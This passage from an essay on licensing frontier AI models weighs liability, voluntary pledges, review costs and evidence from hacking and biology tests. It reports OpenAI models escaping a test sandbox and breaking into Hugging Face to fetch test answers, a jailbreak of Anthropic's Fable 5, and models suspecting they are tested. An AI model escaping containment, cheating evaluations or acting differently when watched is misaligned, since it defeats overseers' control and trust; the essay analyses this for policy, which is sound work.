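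Even if the victims identify which model was used, a court has to divide the blame between its developer and the criminal. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes settling this by protecting developers from such claims if they submit to private certification, though they would remain liable for harm from their own use of their models.

Administrative cost, the last criterion, favors lawsuits, because courts spend money only after someone suffers harm, while inspectors must also examine products that are safe. But lawsuits are expensive too. Shavell cites estimates that they cost a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. A frontier regulator would also have few companies to inspect. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would limit binding federal rules to a handful of well-resourced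 developers.

Lawsuits are probably good enough for everyday harms, such as bad tax advice or a crashed website, but they are likely to fail after an epidemic or an attack on the power grid because the victims can't identify the developer or the developer can't pay. Shavell concluded that the law should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment. But he counts any safety standard as regulation, even one that inspectors enforce only after a product is on sale. There are also alternatives to regulation. Shavell lists minimum asset requirements and criminal penalties as responses to firms that can't pay, and Trout wants compulsory catastrophe insurance, ideally from a mutual insurer that covers the few major developers.

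### Voluntary commitments

Companies have also promised to restrain themselves. Fifteen made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, and the leading developers later published their own safety frameworks.

The record since then is poor. Over two years, each of the three leading developers "walked back or worked around its own safety commitments", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026), and no outside standard prevented this. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached agreed danger limits. Some of them made a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic received the highest overall grade in the institute's index, a C+.

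Both groups campaign for binding rules, but Anthropic itself announced the best-known retreat from a safety commitment. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures, as Shapero (2026) reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. Anthropic explained that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

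Anthropic may be right about that. In Gan's model, too, when one lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety benefit. But if a company withdraws a promise because its rivals haven't matched it, the promise can't replace a law, and the company's reasoning supports a rule that binds everyone. OpenAI's June plan also called for more than voluntary commitments and company policies.

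Voluntary restraint has had some successes. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview though no law required it to. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August, Kahn reported. Weakening a pledge also does not necessarily lead to a dangerous release. Still, both companies decided for themselves when to stop and for how long, and SB 53 requires them to follow their own frameworks but lets them weaken those frameworks.

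### Aircraft, medicines, nuclear plants and drivers

The claim that review before release works is based largely on its success in other industries. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic preferred transparency laws, partly because regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and partly because a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to control them easily. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft.

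The FAA's certification rule is stricter than the blocking power Anthropic proposed, because a manufacturer needs the agency's certificate before it can sell a new type of airliner. Such comparisons hold only if a regulator can specify the hazard, test for it and contain a product that turns out to be dangerous.

Aircraft do well on all three counts. Engineers know how an airliner can fail, they can bend a wing until it breaks, and the FAA can ground every plane of a faulty type. *Certified Safe* (2024), a plan for applying the FAA's procedure to AI, counted only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, though a collision near Washington in January 2025 has since killed 67 people. Under the plan, a developer would need authorization to start training. It would then agree with the regulator on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one, and could deploy the model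 only after passing them. The plan includes the list and the experiments among its five major challenges. Regulators can't yet write down everything that a safe model must be unable to do. They could order a developer to switch off a hosted model, much as the FAA grounds a plane, but people who had downloaded an open-weight model could keep running it.

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of the strep drug sulfanilamide after testing its flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not its safety. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The deaths led Congress to require, a year later, that companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. AI developers test their products far more seriously than that company did, but no American law requires them to pass those tests.

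However, a drug is easier to test than a model because the harm appears in the person who takes it, at a known dose, and researchers can recruit volunteers. The worst harms from a model may depend on a determined criminal, so evaluators have to imitate one. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro rejects the comparison for another reason. He considers AI models information products, closer to software, publishing or speech than to drugs, and the United States has long refused to make publishers seek permission before publishing. This objection is stronger for a model that explains a textbook than for one that can break into a computer on its own.

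The hazards of a nuclear plant are well understood. Engineers can test its parts, though not a full meltdown, and a thick concrete building surrounds the reactor in case they have made a mistake. Amodei thinks the most powerful AI systems may come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material, which might call for stricter rules than he now proposes. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that controls on nuclear weapons were somewhat enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is very hard to obtain, while the main techniques for building AI are common knowledge. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to enriched uranium. They regard export controls on chips as a modest measure that cannot keep dangerous capabilities from spreading for long.

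In August Sacks called the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the Departments of Motor Vehicles, the state offices that issue driver's licenses and are notorious for long waits. He predicted "long queues" of models awaiting approval and a handicap against China, which he said would not adopt the same constraints.

Kahn replied that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars. San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000, though he conceded that big chains can comply more easily. He added that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labeling AI content, and that America won the Cold War while strictly controlling nuclear material. These examples show that an industry can thrive under regulation, but not that an agency could review AI models quickly enough. China's labeling rules are also weak evidence of whether it would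 hold back a dangerous model.

The driving test is a poor guide to AI licensing because an examiner knows which skills matter and can watch the applicant use them for half an hour, and a bad driver can do only limited damage. DMV queues are also a poor guide, because a DMV serves millions of people, while CSIS counted only about eighteen models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as of May 2026. Unless every update needed its own approval, long waits would come from slow reviews rather than the number of applicants.

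### The "normal technology" objection

The main counterargument to licensing is that harm depends less on the model than on how people use it and how well their targets defend themselves. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and developed it in their 2026 essay.

Kapoor and Narayanan start from what an attacker needs besides AI. Someone who wants to spread a virus needs materials, specialized equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from text. A government can intervene at each point, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures also work against attackers who have never used AI. To defend against hackers, they want rewards for people who report flaws, and AI-assisted testing for hospitals, schools and power grids. They call this approach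 resilience.

In their view, restricting models relies on a single chokepoint. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, the restrictions would fail, and a society that had neglected its other defenses would suffer more. Governments would also have to keep extending the restrictions, from new releases to open-weight models and perhaps to the movement of researchers. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later gave up most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

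Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limits on access may help in the short run and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. But they ask for a stronger justification when a rule is precautionary, when it burdens companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, or when the executive bypasses normal lawmaking. A licensing law would usually be precautionary and might burden such companies, but Congress would have passed it in the normal way.

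Supporters of licensing can answer that building resilience takes years and that review could provide some of that time. Sexton, for instance, wants new models to go first to trusted defenders of critical infrastructure. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the federal government has done little to build resilience and is not known for doing it well. That weakens their alternative, but it hardly strengthens the case for licensing, since the same government would run the licensing agency.

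The objection is strongest for hacking, where a patch can make an attack useless, and weaker for a new virus if it spreads before a vaccine is ready. It is weakest for loss of control. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, no criminal had misused them, and OpenAI itself was involved.

### Open weights, foreign developers and models in private use

Even a good review can't assess models that are never submitted to it. Castro argues that foreign companies will keep building frontier models, some with open weights, so American firms would bear the burden while determined attackers downloaded an alternative. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by "at most a few months".

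Tom Wheeler made a similar argument in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). As chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, he oversaw more than three million licenses to use the airwaves, and the agency still had to hunt for pirate stations. One was a laptop and a transmitter hidden in a Brooklyn attic. Wheeler expected "pirate AI" to be just as easy, and he thought licenses mainly enrich the companies that hold them. But he did want safety standards and a new federal agency to enforce them. A more recent Brookings article, *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, describes audits and licensing as an emerging consensus.

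The pirate comparison works for small models, which people can modify on a laptop, but nobody can train a frontier model at home. A law could also require foreign companies to get a license before selling a model in the United States, just as imported cars must meet American safety standards, but it would do little to stop people from downloading open-weight models. If an open-weight model matches the licensed models within months, licensing only delays the danger, and the delay is valuable only if defenders use it.

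Gan's model is an argument for openness. In the model, if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead of the others, and all would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. Gan cautions that in practice labs release findings late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals read what the others publish.

The compute threshold has another weakness. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the size of the initial training run is a poorer guide to capability than it was, because developers now gain more from later stages of training and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers.

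Finally, a review before release does not cover a model that its developer uses privately. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) called this a blind spot in many earlier proposals and linked the recent hacks by OpenAI's escaped agents partly to a secret, unreleased model. Only a license to develop, or a blocking power as broad as the one in Amodei's November outline, would cover such a model.

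### What delay costs and what review is worth

Agencies can be slow. Castro points out that the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, while AI companies often develop models in months. Amodei says a typical drug candidate spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process, which he wants sped up even as he proposes a similar agency for AI. Clinical trials take up much of that time and have no equivalent in software, so an AI review could be far shorter. But an official who approves a dangerous model will get more blame than one who delays a safe one, and officials could also use delay for political ends.

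Review pays when

p × s × H > D

where p is the chance that a release causes the harm, s is the share of such releases that review stops, H is the size of the harm, and D is the cost of delay and error. All the values below are illustrative.

Suppose H is $100 billion, p is 1 percent and s is one half. The expected benefit of reviewing one model is then 0.01 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $500 million. If p is 0.1 percent, the benefit falls to $50 million, and if p is 10 percent, it rises to $5 billion.

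If a new model would add a tenth to Anthropic's revenue of $65 billion a year, each month of delay postpones about $540 million in sales. This is only a rough estimate of D, because customers may gain more from a model than they pay for it, and some will buy later. On this estimate, the expected benefit of a one-month review is slightly less than its cost if p is 1 percent and about nine times its cost if p is 10 percent. The table gives the chance of harm above which the expected benefit of review exceeds its cost.

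| Length of review | Cost of delay | Break-even p if review stops half of harmful releases | Break-even p if it stops a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $540 million | 1.1% | 5.4% |
| Six months | $3.25 billion | 6.5% | 32.5% |
| Five years | $32.5 billion | 65% | Never pays |

If reviewers also kept one harmless model in twenty off the market for a year, the average cost per model would rise by $325 million. A one-month review that stops half of harmful releases would then break even if the chance of a harmful release were 1.7 percent, up from 1.1 percent.

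The last column is also a rough guide to what a license adds to a milder rule. If a blocking power would stop 40 percent of harmful releases and a license would stop 50 percent, the license adds only 10 percentage points. A supporter who thinks p is about 2 percent could reasonably favor a one-month review over no rule and still prefer a blocking power to a license.

Open-weight rivals reduce the benefit further. Suppose the harm is equally likely in any month over two years, and an open-weight model with the same ability appears after four months. Blocking the original model then helps for only a sixth of the period. With p at 1 percent, the benefit falls from $500 million to about $83 million.

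Much of the dispute is about p and H. For someone who fears $10 trillion in damage, a p of just 0.01 percent gives the same $500 million benefit. Gan quotes an example from the AI Futures Project in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. In that example, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 40 percent, so s is about 47 percent, close to the half assumed here. With p that high, almost any delay would be worth its cost. But these percentages are the forecasters' judgments, and anyone who shares Kapoor and Narayanan's view would choose much lower ones.

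Congress could limit the cost of delay with a deadline. The drug law of 1938 gave officials 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. A two-month limit on AI reviews would keep the break-even chance at about 2.2 percent if reviewers still caught half of the harmful models in that time. CAISI would struggle to catch that many on its budget of $15 million, an amount Anthropic takes in about every two hours. Sexton wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year, which is less than a fifth of what delaying one model by a month costs in this example.

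## Whether tests and warnings are good enough evidence for a legal decision

The value of a review depends on the chance that a release causes severe harm, and nobody can measure that chance directly. Officials have to infer it from test results and from developers' own warnings. The best-known warning is the one Anthropic gave in April 2026, when it judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. "Too dangerous to release" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence:

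1. The model can do something dangerous in a test. The evidence is a test whose conditions are public, ideally run by somebody the developer doesn't pay.
2. It does this better than the tools people already have. Showing this takes a comparison in which every tool gets the same task, budget and hints.
3. Attackers would gain from having it. Relevant evidence includes records of real attacks and trials with people who have roughly an attacker's skills.
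4. Serious harm would follow. This depends on how many attackers would use the model and how much damage they could do before defenders responded.

A test showing that a model can break into a network does not establish that the model outperforms existing tools, that criminals would use it, or that their attacks would cause serious losses. A free hacking tool might have broken into the same test network. A model that beats every existing tool might be of little use to criminals who already get in with stolen passwords. If criminals did adopt it, their targets might still fix the flaws before losing much.

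How much an agency must show depends on the law. If a model succeeds in a test, an agency can reasonably order more tests or better protection against theft. Before keeping the model off the market, the agency should also know whether it adds anything to what attackers can already get, because if it doesn't, the ban would prevent nothing. California's SB 53 similarly excludes information that people could find without AI. To issue an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, an agency would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk.

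### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced on April 7 that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws, many of which it described as critical. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the company would hold the model back until it had safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities. Meanwhile, selected partners would use it to repair important software under Project Glasswing.

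Anthropic's security researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave technical details of only a few of the flaws in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, because more than 99 percent were still unpatched. For some of the others, they published digital fingerprints of confidential reports. Once a report is released, anyone can check it against its fingerprint. A match proves that Anthropic had the report in April, but not that the report is correct.

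The figure of "thousands" rested mostly on the model's own judgment. Human experts checked 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of them, and Carlini and colleagues projected from that sample to the rest. The cost of less than $50 covers only the run that found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, and nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The whole search took a thousand runs and cost almost $20,000, though it also turned up several dozen other findings.

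Their evidence that the model could turn flaws into working attacks was more direct. Given known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced working attack programs 181 times, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, did so twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also got complete attack programs by leaving the model to work overnight. This suggests that less skilled attackers would gain from the model, although an engineer at an AI company is not a typical novice.

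Some critics dismissed the announcement as marketing, and others asked for missing numbers. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, pointed out that the model's 244-page technical report contained no count of previously unknown flaws, no breakdown by severity and no list of flaws that software vendors had confirmed. The report also lacked a false-positive rate, which would show how often the model reported a flaw that wasn't there.

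### What outsiders confirmed

Anthropic has since published counts that address some of these complaints. The May figures below come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and cover only open-source flaws that Mythos Preview itself rated high or critical. The November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026), cover every severity, and include flaws found by other Claude models.

| | May 22, rated high or critical | November 2, all severities |
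|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,587 (91%) | 6,009 (94%) |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 75 | 629 |

Mythos Preview finds real flaws in large numbers. In May, reviewers checked 1,752 of the flaws it reported and rejected only about one in ten. Its severity ratings are less reliable. The reviewers confirmed 1,094 of the 1,752, or 62 percent, as high or critical, a much lower share than the April sample suggested. About five months after the launch, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude had rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

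The six outside firms that did nearly all the reviewing were working for Anthropic. Their count of real flaws also includes some that other people had already reported and some that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one. That number is low, with patches for 12 percent of the reported flaws in November and 14 percent in May.

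In May Anthropic explained that the usual 90-day period for repairs had only just begun and that volunteer maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to send reports more slowly. The 90 days have now passed for the older reports, but new ones keep arriving and hold down the percentage fixed. Garrity, whose employer sells data on software flaws, also found that Anthropic's records were inconsistent. Its dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. An agency relying on these records would need to know why Anthropic had withdrawn those findings, since a withdrawn finding isn't necessarily false.

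The best outside test of the model's ability to carry out an attack is reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute first set short exercises in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

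The institute then ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. A newer version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which the first version had failed, in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

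The simulated networks had no staff defending them, and setting off alarms did not count against the model. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. These results support the claim that the model can do something dangerous in a test, but they don't show how much it would help someone attack a bank with a full security team.

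### Whether the model was better than existing tools

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), security expert Bruce Schneier flatly denied that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release.

The experience of curl, a file-transfer program installed on billions of devices, partly supports him. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described it in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. Somebody with access to Mythos Preview ran it on about 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent Stenberg a report listing five "confirmed" security flaws. His team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms and the other was an ordinary bug.

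Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was significantly better, though he acknowledged that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find and that the model might do better on other programs. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort then found 18 flaws in curl, all of medium or low severity. The short list from Mythos Preview therefore did not show that curl was nearly free of flaws.

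Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had a very different result. Anthropic reported that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Neither case is a controlled comparison. Curl had already been checked with several AI tools, and the two Firefox searches covered different versions and may have involved different amounts of work.

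In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tried to reproduce some of Anthropic's showcase findings with small, cheap models. Fort works for AISLE, a company with a competing system for finding flaws. He gave eight models the section of the FreeBSD operating system's code that contained a flaw, and all eight spotted it. Only one of the eight fully worked out the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which was harder.

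A reader asked whether the small models could tell when the code had been fixed, so Fort ran six of them three times each on the flawed FreeBSD code and three times each on the repaired version. They flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs, but also flagged the repaired code in 12 of 18. Used alone, most of these models would give a programmer a great many false alarms.

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* does not show that small models could have found the flaws by themselves. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that the small models received the relevant code and hints about it, whereas Mythos Preview had to search whole programs. Fort acknowledges this limit but answers that a well-designed system can search the code and pass promising sections to a cheap model. Attackers could build such a system too, so a regulator should compare complete systems, including the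 software and expertise around the model.

Anthropic's claim of a large advance was more about developing attacks than finding flaws. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that they were most worried by the model's ability to combine flaws into a complete attack. The evidence of an advantage is better for attacks. Fort concedes that Mythos Preview was more inventive than the small models at developing them, and the UK institute compared it with other frontier models under the same conditions. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the runner-up, Opus 4.6, completed 16.

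The advantage over other companies did not last. By May, both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded the UK institute's forecast, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* (2026). In February the institute had estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. If a rival catches up within weeks, holding back one model does little unless the rival's is held back too.

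### What happened outside the tests

A flaw does little harm until somebody exploits it. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 1,061 publicly listed flaws that people had found with AI. By the end of June, attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same share as for flaws in general. They had used one of the 126 that came from Anthropic's program. These figures count against the claim that serious harm would quickly follow, but they cover only published flaws. A flaw that an attacker finds with AI and keeps secret doesn't appear in them until somebody notices the attack.

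When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, they reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company, which hosts AI models and datasets, found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that it had been testing the models' hacking ability with their usual refusals reduced. The models had escaped from an isolated test environment and gone to Hugging Face for the answers to the test.

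The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence that frontier models can do in the real world what they do in simulations. The UK institute had been unable to say how a model would fare against active defenders. OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's working systems, and the company's security team then detected and stopped them. The incident is also direct evidence of loss of control, because nobody had told the models to attack the company.

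It is weaker evidence of what criminals would gain. OpenAI had removed safeguards that ordinary users face and supplied a great deal of computing power, and the damage was limited. Safeguards also hindered the defenders. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial frontier models, the providers' filters blocked them because the material looked like an attack, so they used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Any estimate of what attackers would lose from restrictions should also consider what defenders would lose.

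By autumn there was better evidence that attackers were gaining from AI. At the start of November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, but experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the number of flaws (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

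The NCSC added that the attackers had exploited no new weaknesses and gained no new capability from their tools. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This still helps attackers, who can try more targets for the same money. But the agency attributed the lower cost largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Licensing new frontier models would not affect open models already in circulation, though requiring customer checks might reduce the reselling.

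In December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which has a more alarming title. The two posts are compatible, because attackers may still be using old weaknesses while the best models become capable of much more.

On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet by keeping messages and payments secret. Each company had made its discovery separately while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that the NCSC, the UK's cyber agency, had been briefed by US officials and confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

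These findings support the claims that models can do dangerous work and do it better than existing methods, since human cryptographers had not published these weaknesses. They don't yet show that attackers have gained anything or that serious harm will follow. Both companies and the NCSC saw no immediate threat to the public. A government agency also confirmed findings that were too sensitive to publish, which the claims about Mythos Preview lacked in April. A licensing agency would need to make such checks routinely.

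### The biology trial

It is harder to test how much a model would help someone carry out a biological attack than to test whether it can hack. A hacking test can end with the model inside the target computer, but even if a model answers questions about viruses correctly, somebody still has to do the laboratory work of growing one.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 novices into a group that could use AI models from mid-2025 and a group that had only the internet. The participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together modeled part of the work of producing a virus. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

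Unlike most tests of models, the trial is direct evidence on whether novices benefit from AI. But so few people in either group finished that it could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI doubled the completion rate from 7 to 14 percent, researchers would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, roughly four times as many as took part. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so a modest benefit is possible. The result also doesn't show whether AI helps experienced biologists, who might use a model to solve one difficult problem.

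The models in the trial are now well over a year old. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for biology and chemistry, which covers known types of weapon. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgment but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in advance.

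These are a company's judgments about its own models, and reaching the lower threshold does not show that a novice could finish the laboratory work. The 2025 trial does not rule out that a novice could do so with a 2026 model. Only a new trial could settle the question, and a trial that takes months would be hard to fit within the 60-day deadline that Congress once gave drug reviewers.

### From a test result to a decision

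Even a good test will flag some safe models, and if dangerous models are rare, most of the models it flags may be safe. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous. The test correctly flags 45 of the dangerous models (90 percent) and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 safe ones (10 percent). Only 45 of the 140 flagged models, or about 32 percent, are dangerous.

The table shows how much the result depends on how common dangerous models are to begin with.

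| Share of all models that are dangerous | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 69% | 2.7% |

A second test helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If 5 percent of models are dangerous and the second test is as accurate as the first, a model that both tests flag has an 81 percent chance of being dangerous. Two simulations that both leave out active defenders do not meet this condition, because both may exaggerate what a model could do to a real company.

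No regulator knows the true percentages. If 5 percent of the roughly eighteen models in CSIS's count were dangerous, that would be about one model, far too few to measure how often a test is right. Models' behavior in tests may also be a poor guide to their behavior in use, because they increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In December, the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 percent of cases.

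A 32 percent chance that a flagged model is dangerous may still justify a short delay. Suppose one dangerous model in ten would go on to cause $100 billion in harm. A flagged model would then have about a 3 percent chance of causing that harm. In the earlier example, the break-even chance was 1.1 percent for a one-month delay and 6.5 percent for a six-month delay, if review stops half of harmful releases. The flag would therefore justify holding the model for a month of further tests, but not for six months.

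For a final decision, the burden of proof matters more. An agency that had to show that a flagged model was more likely than not to be dangerous would lose, because the chance of danger is only 32 percent. If the developer had to show that the model was safe, it would probably lose too, because a 68 percent chance of safety is unlikely to satisfy a licensing board.

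## How the alarm of 2026 led to government approval case by case

In April 2026, no official in Washington approved AI models for release. On June 30, the Commerce Secretary announced that his department had approved one, though Congress had passed no law in between.

### From a request to an executive order

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to 12 American technology and financial firms and then to about 40 more software companies, while consulting US security agencies, as Herrera and Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026). In the spring the White House asked it not to widen access further, according to a Wall Street Journal report discussed in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials feared that the model's hacking ability would reach the wrong people. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more customers as well as the government.

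Anthropic could legally have ignored the request, but its relations with the administration were already bad. In February the Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, called the new arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

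Anthropic later gave officials a list of 111 more organizations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. The company then said it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company cut the firm off soon after the government asked. Some news reports named SK Telecom, which denied any link with China. The episode still damaged trust, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was soon pressing for emergency export controls.

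Meanwhile, the White House was working on a formal policy. It prepared an executive order with a 90-day government review of new models, but abandoned that order on May 21. On June 2 Trump signed a milder one, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner received it. Developers and officials would choose those partners together. The director of the NSA would decide which models were covered, using classified tests of hacking ability. The order doesn't mention tests for biological weapons.

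The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause limits only what officials may do under that section. Another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, so the order does not ban licensing altogether. Companies can't enforce any of it in court, because the order creates no legal rights. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those other laws.

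### The directive of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to selected partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

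Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking ability of every company's frontier models, according to Herrera and Nolan. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reported.

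The two sides give different accounts of June 12. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a national security threat without describing it. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had shut off both models for everyone.

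The letter required Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. Foreign persons included people living in the United States on temporary visas and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Violations could bring criminal and civil penalties. Americans could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at such short notice.

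Officials blamed Anthropic for the export controls, which one called "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported a similar complaint from a senior official. David Sacks, by then an adviser to Trump, alleged that Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak as not serious and refused to fix it. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a second motive, citing an anonymous source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear which group this was or how it had got in. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this suspicion in their talks about the jailbreak.

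The company said that night in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) that, as far as it knew, the jailbreak essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It warned that if the government recalled every model with such a narrow weakness, no frontier developer could release anything. In a later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), it acknowledged that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It then gave the same task to eight other models, and all of them could do it, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

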